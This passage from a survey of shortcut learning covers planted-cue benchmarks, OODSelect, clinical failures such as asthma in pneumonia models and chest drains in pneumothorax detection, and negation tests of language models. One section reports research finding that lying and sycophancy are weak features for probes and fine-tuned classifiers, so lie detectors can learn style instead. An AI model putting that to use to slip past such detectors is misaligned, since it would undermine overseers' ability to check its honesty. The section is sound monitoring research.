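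Reversed cases therefore make up 10% to 20% of the training data. This is lower than the 25% error rate from using shape, so the theory predicts that a network will rely on colour. As predicted, networks trained in the standard way relied on colour, with high accuracy on the training data and below-chance accuracy on the test data.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the idea in a simulation and varies the cue's strength. Colour agrees with the label with probability *p* in training and 1 − *p* in the test. As *p* increased from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%, while a predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. At *p* = 0.98, colour alone would have scored 2% on the test, so the classifier still made some use of shape.

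Colored MNIST is a somewhat unfair test, because the wrong labels make colour the better evidence in training.

### Waterbirds with and without reversed cases

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds over land, 184 landbirds over water, 56 waterbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water, so the background matches the bird type in 95% of the images in each class. The dataset has no deliberately wrong labels.

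Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on other photographs, on the full set and then on the set without its 240 reversed images. They did the same with two methods for reducing reliance on a cue, Group DRO and DFR. Group DRO is the worst-group training that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with the dataset, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data.

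| Training method | Worst group, full training set | Worst group, no reversed images in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Removing 5% of the images lowered the performance of standard training from well above chance to well below it. The two corrective methods then did even worse. They work by giving extra weight to reversed cases, but the remaining images included none.

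Average accuracy with standard training fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. But averages on Waterbirds are hard to compare between papers. Papers usually weight each group by its share of the training data, so the two reversed groups together count for 5% of the average. Roder and Schweighofer count every test image equally.

Much larger pretraining sets have not removed the problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained a simple classifier on the outputs of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that had learned from huge collections of captioned pictures. With the usual 95% correlation, the worst groups scored 61.6% and 67.4%. With no reversed images in training, they scored 24.5% and 21.9%. On a second task, every woman in the training pictures was in a kitchen and every man on a construction site, and the CLIP classifier's worst group scored 5.3%. Roder and Schweighofer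 also tested Qwen3-VL, a model that takes instructions, without training it on Waterbirds. It scored 70.6% on its worst group when they told it to ignore the background, and much less when they didn't.

Both datasets are still in regular use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, and on two natural datasets.

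### Exceptions learned by heart

Checking whether a network gets the reversed training examples right can miss a shortcut, because the network can use the shortcut for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre of the universe and added epicycles for the planets that didn't fit.

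In one simulated task, each input has a concept feature that separates the classes, a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a block of random numbers unique to that example. The cue is five times larger in scale, so the network learns it first. The random numbers carry no information about the label, but they identify the example, as a scratch on one photograph would.

When Bayat and colleagues left the random numbers out, the network learned the cue, got the common cases right, and then had to learn the concept to fit the reversed ones. It then classified new reversed cases correctly. With the random numbers included, the network fitted the reversed training examples by recognising them individually. Its training loss fell to zero, leaving no training signal to learn the concept. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this result for a linear classifier. As the training set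 grows, training accuracy tends to 100% while the prediction on any new input tends to whatever the cue indicates, provided there are enough example-specific features and the cue is easy enough to learn.

The XOR model could not fail this way because it trained on fresh examples at every step. This failure is also hard to notice, because a model can have perfect training accuracy on reversed cases and still get new ones wrong. An evaluator who reuses reversed examples from the training data may therefore only be testing memorization.

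Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in Waterbirds using self-influence, which is how much the network's confidence in the right answer for a training image drops if that image is left out of training. They estimated it because retraining once per image would take too long. Under standard training, reversed images had higher self-influence than common ones, and accuracy was 97.3% on average but 72.6% for the worst group. Their method uses predictions on held-out data to increase the loss on examples that a network gets wrong unless it has trained on them. It evened out the self-influence scores and raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1%.

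### Data that fit several rules

If the training data contain no reversed cases, a model has no exceptions to memorise, and the cue fits every example as well as the concept does. Aligned AI, a company that works on how AI systems extend concepts to new situations, which it calls concept extrapolation, built a small benchmark around this problem. Its HappyFaces dataset contains photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD".

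A classifier that uses the word and one that uses the mouth both classify every labelled image correctly. They disagree about a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, and the labels don't determine which is correct, since the developer might have wanted either an emotion detector or a text reader. The benchmark therefore requires the algorithm to produce both classifiers, so that a lucky guess at one isn't rewarded. To do this, the algorithm also gets unlabelled images, including some where the word contradicts the expression. A person can then identify the intended classifier by looking at one of these contradictory images.

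The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. An algorithm can easily reach 75% by returning the text classifier twice, because that classifier is always right about text and right half the time about expressions. A result is more impressive when the algorithm needs fewer mixed images. One existing method worked best when about half the unlabelled images were mixed, far more than a developer could usually count on.

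Cropping the word off the pictures and training on the faces would work, but only because the person doing the cropping already knows which part of the image matters. The methods that now do well on Waterbirds without reversed cases also rely on someone knowing this. Roder and Schweighofer had people mark which patches contained the bird in 287 images, trained a small network to find the bird in the rest, and pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. This created the missing reversed cases, and worst-group accuracy rose to 92.2%.

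Zaazou and Thomas also pasted cut-out objects onto random backgrounds. They averaged the model's internal representation of each object over many backgrounds, then trained the model to produce that average whatever the background was. Classifiers trained on perfectly correlated Waterbirds data reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% with CLIP and 92.7% with SigLIP 2. They believe this was the first result above 90% in that setting. As few as 50 cut-out objects were nearly enough. But they point out that the method can't help when the cue is part of the object, as in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where gender is the cue for hair colour. It would also do harm if the task were to recognise the habitat.

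Developers can create the same situation in text by filtering the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does so deliberately with restaurant reviews, limiting the training set to positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't. This gives 4,038 training examples and leaves 4,279 counterexamples for the test.

### Which of two features a language model learns

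A 2026 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to predict which rule a network trained on such data would follow.

The researchers paired yes-or-no features of a text, such as whether it is in Spanish or English and whether it is code or prose. They trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. In this example it had learned to recognise the language. They repeated this with pairs drawn from 37 features, including lying, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), emotional tone, all capitals, and leetspeak, in which digits replace some of the letters. This gave 663 usable pairs. They used each pair twice, swapping the training and test combinations the second time, for a total of 1,326 experiments. Nearly all the main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open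 language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features.

The experiments compared two ways of making a classifier. Fine-tuning continues training the whole model until it outputs the right label. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading, and training it leaves the model unchanged. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

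For each contest, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier favoured feature A over feature B on the two held-out cells, as an average of the log-odds. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength *s*, chosen so that

preference for A over B ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B.

The ratings work like chess ratings. When refitted with one pair left out, they correctly predicted the winner of that pair for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

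For probes, there is a simple reason why one number is enough. Suppose each feature shifts the average activation by a fixed vector, **u** for the first feature and **v** for the second, in one direction if the feature is present and in the opposite direction if it is absent. The two training classes are then at **u** + **v** and −**u** − **v**, measured from a common baseline, and a simple probe points along **u** + **v**. A test passage with only the first feature is at **u** − **v**, so its score is

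(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|².

The score is positive if **u** is longer than **v**, so the probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. Real activations are more complicated, but the size of the shift predicted probe strength well. It predicted fine-tuning results less well, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

Language and leetspeak, which run through a whole passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a text's references to its author as an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on examples in which the lies also differ from the truths in style could therefore learn the style instead. One test passage consisted entirely of absurd falsehoods about ocean tides, written in a flat tone, and the fine-tuned classifier sorted it by tone, at odds of about 270 to 1. In a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B,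 fine-tuning picked up the safety-related features somewhat better, especially harmfulness, but most remained weak.

**Naming the feature.** Fine-tuned models usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt named it, for example by asking the model to classify texts by how many figures they contain and to ignore everything else. This had little effect on the probe, even though its activations came from a model given the same instruction. The instruction seems to change how the model answers without much changing how it represents the passage.

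Reversing the correlation between two concepts usually didn't change which one the model learned, but there were exceptions, almost all in fine-tuning. These exceptions show that strength alone doesn't determine which concept a model learns. For example, the model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. The model also switched between learning sycophancy and learning hedging when their correlation was reversed. So a developer who finds that a model ignores a cue under one correlation can't assume that it will ignore the cue under the opposite one.

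**Adding reversed cases.** Adding counterexamples to the training data helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers also trained a classifier on three of the four cells, with the third labelled by the weaker feature, and tested it on the last. It got the last cell right in 69% of pairs, so learning one kind of reversed case does not guarantee learning the other. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

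AI agents ran most of the experiments, to a human's design, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author rates the project as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. The author also thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The biggest worry is that the generated passages may be flawed. Probe rankings were almost identical in four other models, which suggests that they don't depend much on the choice of model. This is less reassuring about the passages, since a flaw in the text could affect every model.

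### Shortcut and concept inside the model

The Redwood derivation treats a feature as a direction in the model's activations. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, uses such directions to look for harmful shortcuts during training. Singh trains one probe to read out the concept and another to read out the cue, takes their weight vectors *w*_c and *w*_s, and defines entanglement as the size of the cosine of the angle between them:

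|*w*_c · *w*_s| / (‖*w*_c‖ ‖*w*_s‖).

A value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular, and 1 means they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model may represent a cue without using it, and that the danger comes when the cue's direction aligns with the concept's.

Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One planted cue was capitalisation, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a speaker label at the start of the text. A third experiment used the word-overlap cue that MultiNLI already contains. When 99% of the training examples had the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on reviews without the cue fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama fell to chance, and not far below it, because the cue was removed from these test reviews rather than reversed.

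Entanglement was high for capitalisation and lower for the speaker label, although probes could read the label almost perfectly. Adding a penalty on entanglement to the training loss raised accuracy on both capitalisation and word overlap, but had no effect on accuracy for the speaker label. A rival method, which trains the model once and then again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong, did badly. On the capitalisation data, Llama made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 examples in the first round, so there were very few examples to reweight.

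Low entanglement may not mean that a cue is harmless. In the main experiment, Llama's accuracy with and without the speaker label differed by 30 points, twice the gap for word overlap. The penalty reportedly improved accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it worked, which is surprising for separate training runs on different models and tasks. The measure takes little compute and is worth trying, but someone should replicate these results before relying on it.

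### Two cues at once

Most datasets with planted shortcuts contain one cue, far fewer than real photographs do. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues planted two. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to classify a car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The background and an extra object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. Both cues match in 90.25% of these images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

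Standard training reached 97.6% on test data with the same proportions as the training set. For each method, the table shows the drop in percentage points from its score on that data when one or both cues were reversed.

| Training method | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
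| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO needs labels for each cue. When trained with labels only for the background, the network relied less on the background and more than twice as much on the object, and the same happened the other way round. An evaluator who sliced the test data only by background would have recorded a success. Even accuracy on images with both cues reversed would have looked encouraging, since it rose from about 28% to about 40%.

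Methods that infer the cue labels often assume that a network learns the shortcut first, so its early predictions reveal the cue. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues found that stopping after the first pass therefore identified the background but strengthened the object shortcut, while stopping after the second did the reverse.

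A better method trains a separate last layer for each known cue, using images altered to disrupt that cue. It then combines the layers' outputs according to the kind of alteration each test image resembles. This cut the loss with both cues reversed to 5.9 points. The method doesn't need cue labels on individual images, but someone has to list the cues.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Experiments with planted cues are good evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that fails on reversed cases, and that the failure depends on how often those cases appear in training. They are much weaker evidence about which cues a model has learned from natural data or how to remove them.

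*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how 22 training methods ranked on different benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, and scores on the two were negatively correlated across methods. A developer who chose a method by its Waterbirds score could easily pick one that does poorly on other data.

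Bell and colleagues argue that three things determine how much trouble a cue causes: how often it goes with the label, how easily the model can detect it, and how hard the concept is to learn. The usual measures capture only the first. They propose a statistic, *K*, that depends on all three. To compute it, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then take the logarithm of how much better the second model predicts the labels of the worst group. Waterbirds has a *K* of 1.32. A copy with city and countryside backgrounds has the same *K*, as it should if *K* measures the structure of the task and not the scenery. In a set of Asian and European animals and plants, region was hard to recognise from the pictures, and *K* was only 0.22. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47, so its difficulty seems to have little to do with the cue.

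They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose *K* is closest to that of one's own data. But calculating *K* requires labels for the cue, so this doesn't help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

Some results do carry over to natural photographs. Zaazou and Thomas used pasted composites for training, then tested their method on CounterAnimal, which has natural photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy improved by more than 10 points over the original models.

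The trade-off between cues also appears in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Li and colleagues noticed that many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their contacts. No carton picture in the standard validation set has one, so ordinary testing could not reveal whether models used it. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures made it rely less on texture but more on the watermark. Li and colleagues had to find this cue in the existing pictures, because experiments with planted cues would not have revealed it.

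## Reversals found in real benchmarks and clinical data

Nobody planted the carton watermark in ImageNet, and researchers found it only because they looked through the training pictures. Such cues may be rare, or ordinary datasets may be full of them. There is good evidence that image classifiers that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, which seems to favour the view that such cues are rare.

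### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from a different time or place, such as later satellite images or wildlife cameras in new locations. When they plotted each model's two accuracies as a point, the points lay close to a rising straight line on most datasets.

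These plots use probit axes, which stretch the ends of the range, so the step from 98% to 99% takes up more space than the step from 50% to 51%. *R*² measures how well a line fits the points (1 is a perfect fit). It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 satellite-image models. Almost every model lost accuracy on the new data, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

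According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers have often taken the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Their reasoning is that if many models owed their high scores to shortcuts, we would expect some of the best to fall behind when the cues changed.

Li's two-input model shows why this doesn't follow. When the cue was only slightly weaker than in training, the shortcut classifier still made fewer errors overall than the invariant rule, as the line predicts, but it got every reversed case wrong. The line can therefore rise for the whole population even when the signal is completely reversed in one part of it.

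### Early exceptions

Miller and colleagues reported some exceptions themselves. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect tumours in images from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative correlation in the same data between performance on the familiar hospitals and performance on the new one. ("ID" is short for in-distribution, meaning data like the training data.) They retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks, using ten random seeds and between one and ten epochs for each, which gave 1,000 classifiers. The correlation was negative within nearly every network.

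The classifiers differed little in accuracy on familiar data, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 with a penalty that pushed each classifier to rely on different features. Their accuracies covered a much wider range, which made the downward trend obvious, although an upward trend also appeared. Accuracy improved on both kinds of data up to a point, after which gains on one came with losses on the other.

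Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the falling lines disappeared. Comparing many architectures doesn't necessarily help, since different architectures often learn similar things. They found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets, though one of these was Waterbirds, where the cue is planted.

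### How OODSelect works

The falling lines in Camelyon17 involve whole test sets. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for them inside test sets where the overall line rises. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps:

1. Train *N* models on the familiar data and record each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
2. Run every model on all *d* examples in the new data, and fill in a matrix **Z** with a row for each model and a column for each example. *Z*_ij is 1 if model *i* is right on example *j*, and 0 if it is wrong.
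3. Define a selection vector **s** with one entry per example, which is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Model *i*'s accuracy on the subset is then Σ_j *Z*_ij *s*_j / Σ_j *s*_j.
4. For a chosen subset size *S*, search for the **s** that gives the lowest correlation, across models, between familiar accuracy and subset accuracy.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search therefore lets each entry of **s** take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

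corr(familiar accuracy, subset accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σ_j *s*_j)²,

where the second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size and λ sets how strictly. The models and their familiar accuracies stay fixed throughout. Only the choice of new examples changes.

An invented case with three models and eight images shows what the search is looking for:

| Model | Familiar accuracy | Right on images 1–6 | Right on images 7–8 | Right on all eight |
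|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 80% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 90% | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Across all eight images, the models rank in the same order as on the familiar data. On images 7 and 8 the order is reversed, so OODSelect would pick those two.

### What it found

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to seven test sets. On the full sets, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse line and looked for the largest subset that had one. The shares below are rounded.

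| New data | Models | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 1,800 | 55,000 (75%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 710 | 25,000 (50%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 (40%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 4,200 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
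| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 (25%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 2,804 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using it leaves their conclusions unchanged. That claim is fair for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but at these subset sizes the rank correlation is positive for PACS and for hospital 5, so a handful of unusual models may well produce the negative figure there.

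### Would an optimiser always find such a subset?

With up to 146,722 examples to choose from, a search could perhaps make almost any correlation negative by collecting examples that good models happened to get wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues' best safeguard against this was to test each subset on different models from those used to choose it. They selected examples using 60% of the models, tuned the procedure on another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the last 20%. Accidental mistakes by the first group would not recur in the last.

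The held-out models might still resemble the others, since models such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have similar architectures. In a further test, each architecture family appeared on only one side of the split. The inverse correlation on chest X-rays weakened but remained, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to particular families and part is common to networks trained on these data.

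Random subsets of the sizes in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, almost the same as the full sets. This shows that taking a smaller sample doesn't reverse the correlation, as most people would expect.

The remaining control is meant to separate reversed examples from difficult ones. Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that the most models got wrong and found mostly near-zero correlations. This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the smallest subsets the correlation is often exactly 0.00, probably because no model gets any of the examples right, which leaves no differences to correlate. In larger subsets it is sometimes negative. It is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified chest X-rays, which would count as an inverse line by the paper's threshold. OODSelect reaches −0.98 at the same size, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the X-rays. For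 2,500 images from hospital 5, however, the two correlations are closer, at −0.48 for the most misclassified images and −0.61 for OODSelect.

The objection fails in its simple form because better models get some examples wrong more often than weaker models do, and the same examples show this pattern in models that were not used to choose them.

### What 75% of the X-rays means

In MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, says that the model that performs best on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. These percentages don't measure how many patients the model fails.

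The correlation is based on average accuracy over a subset, so the subset can include many examples that have nothing to do with the reversal. In the invented case, images 7 and 8 reverse the ranking. Suppose all three models are right on images 1 and 2, and only B and C are right on image 3. Adding these three images to the subset gives accuracies of 80%, 80% and 60% for A, B and C, and the correlation is still strongly negative. The subset now contains five of the eight images, or 63%, although only two of them favour the weaker models. Similarly, the 75% figure is the largest share of X-rays that the search could include before the correlation rose above −0.3. The share of individual X-rays that better models tend to get wrong could be much smaller.

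Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on a subset can be negatively correlated even when every model beats chance. If one model scores 95% on familiar data and 70% on the subset, and another scores 90% and 75%, the correlation is negative, but both models are well above chance on a two-way question. This happened on the Camelyon17 subsets, where every model was above chance, while on Terra Incognita some were near or below it. Near-total failure, such as BERT's on HANS, is a much stronger result than a negative correlation, and OODSelect seldom establishes it.

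The method also doesn't identify a cue. Labelling errors can produce an inverse subset, just as a shortcut can. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong and one that misreads it is marked right, so better models score lower on such images. The chest X-ray sources also used different annotation guidelines. A model that had learned the first four sources' conventions very well might disagree more often with the fifth source's labels because the right answer is defined differently there, even if no cue is involved. Running the same search on held-out data from the familiar sources would help by showing how large an inverse subset exists before the hospital changes.

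Where patient records were available, Salaudeen and colleagues compared the selected X-rays with the rest. The share with no finding was almost the same, at 39% in the subset and 38% in the full set, so the subset isn't simply a collection of sicker or healthier patients. But it differed significantly by sex and race, and in how often the X-rays showed certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or support devices such as tubes. These differences suggest where to look for a cue but don't show that the models used one.

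The inverse lines also depended on the models' training data. Vision-language models, tested without training on the familiar data, had positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets may have been unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

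Inverse subsets exist in several popular benchmarks, and they can be large in at least two of them. Salaudeen and colleagues state in their conference abstract that the line can rise simply because the average pools different kinds of example. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a rising line as proof that shortcuts are rare. Nobody has yet measured what share of real inputs are reversed cases.

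### Asthma and pneumonia

In the clinical cases, unlike in OODSelect, researchers can name the cue and explain it. But these cases can't be used to estimate how often reversals occur, because each was found only when someone happened to be able to read a model's rules or took the time to go through its mistakes.

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a system in that project learned a readable rule assigning patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients.

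The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die described the data correctly. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. A model that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

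The neural networks in the project were more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression and did not use the networks on patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see the weight on asthma and change its sign. They reasonably assumed, but could not check, that the networks had learned the rule too. They could have removed the asthma problem from the networks, but they were more worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed, such as one about pregnant women, who might also have received more intensive treatment.

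Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients from the same project. Like the earlier model, it gave lower risk scores to patients with asthma, and it also did so for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same explanation for these other groups, because such patients may get care earlier.

Unlike in Waterbirds, splitting the test data by asthma would not have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma really did die less often, and a model that predicted this would have scored well on them. The reversed case is a patient with asthma who is sent home because of the model's prediction, and the dataset has few or none of those. The label recorded who died after receiving the usual care, but the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without it, and someone with medical knowledge had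 to notice the difference.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. An X-ray taken after treatment may therefore show both the pneumothorax and the drain. Untreated cases can be fatal and are the most important for a detector to find.

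*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as drained or undrained, and found drains in 80% of them.

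The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When it raised an alarm, it was right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. (The three AUC figures don't quite fit together. If all three used the same negative images, the overall figure would be about 0.91. The gap between the subgroups is large enough that this hardly matters.)

In the terms used for Waterbirds, the drain is the cue, and the reversed cases are untreated pneumothoraces and X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax, perhaps because the treatment has worked. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), classifiers were consistently more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. This held across two datasets and both sexes. A difference in difficulty between treated and untreated cases wouldn't easily explain why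 a drain also raises the scores of patients without pneumothorax.

Difficulty may still account for part of the gap. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, so the untreated ones may be smaller and harder to see. To separate the two effects cleanly, researchers would need two versions of the same X-ray, one with the drain and one without. Image generation makes such pairs possible.

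An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had learned something about collapsed lungs as well as using the drain. This failure is milder than the word "shortcut" may suggest, but it is still serious because the overall score came mostly from patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed.

A model can do worse on a subgroup because its cases are harder, even without a misleading cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture detector that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are hard to see.

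### Cancer biomarkers

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images, as a cheaper alternative to a laboratory test. Their paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, covered more than 8,000 patient samples and four types of cancer. Many of the genetic features occur together in the training data, so models learn a mixture of them instead of the one they are supposed to detect.

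*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the University of Warwick's press release for the study, gives the example of mutations in the gene BRAF. These often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that a tumour's DNA repair has broken down. A model can learn to predict the mutation from signs of MSI, and its predictions become unreliable in patients who have one without the other.

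The researchers tested models within groups of similar patients, such as those with MSI-positive tumours, and accuracy fell substantially. All patients in such a group have the same MSI status, so the cue is absent rather than reversed, and the drop shows that the models depended on it. A model that relied entirely on MSI would be wrong on every reversed case, which is either an MSI-positive tumour without the mutation or a mutated tumour without MSI.

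The comparison with a simple baseline may be the more damaging result. For some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%, so most of the apparent skill was available without a model. Dawood's co-author Fayyaz Minhas says the tools can still be useful in research and screening but should not yet replace molecular tests.

### A complete failure that is not a reversal

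A newer study of pneumothorax reports results that could easily be mistaken for a reversal. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, and their answers often included a fluent explanation that the lungs were well expanded. On the same images, MedGemma-4B detected 38% and Lingshu-7B detected 67%.

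The result was the same on a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand, so faulty labels don't explain it. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found only 4% in the first dataset.

The two models that scored zero on the slice also answered "no" to all 432 X-rays without a pneumothorax, which was correct. A model that had reversed the signal would have answered "yes" to those 432, so the zero score is not evidence of a reversal. Averaged over positives and negatives, the two models' accuracy was exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by ignoring the image.

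Relying on the chest drain does not explain this failure either. In a sample of 150 X-rays with a pneumothorax, Qwen reported a drain in 52.7% but no pneumothorax in any of them. A model that relied on the drain would have got many of those right.

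## Paired tests of language models: negation and altered riddles

Sentences are easy to edit, whereas a patient cannot be X-rayed at the same moment with and without a chest drain. An evaluator can take a question that a model answers correctly, insert "not", and ask it again. Two inputs form a *counterfactual pair* when they differ by one controlled edit and the evaluator knows how that edit affects the right answer. *Pair consistency* is the share of pairs on which the model answers both members correctly. Because the members share a topic and most of their words, a gap in accuracy between the original and edited questions is unlikely to come from harder subject matter in one group.

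### Questions with "not" in them

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of this kind from six existing benchmarks. Two benchmarks test factual knowledge, two test reasoning about invented worlds, and two contain questions about images. A program found the part of each question that asks for the answer and negated it with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked that each negated question was grammatical and clear, and that the negation covered the whole statement. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 candidates, many of them because "never" also refers to time.

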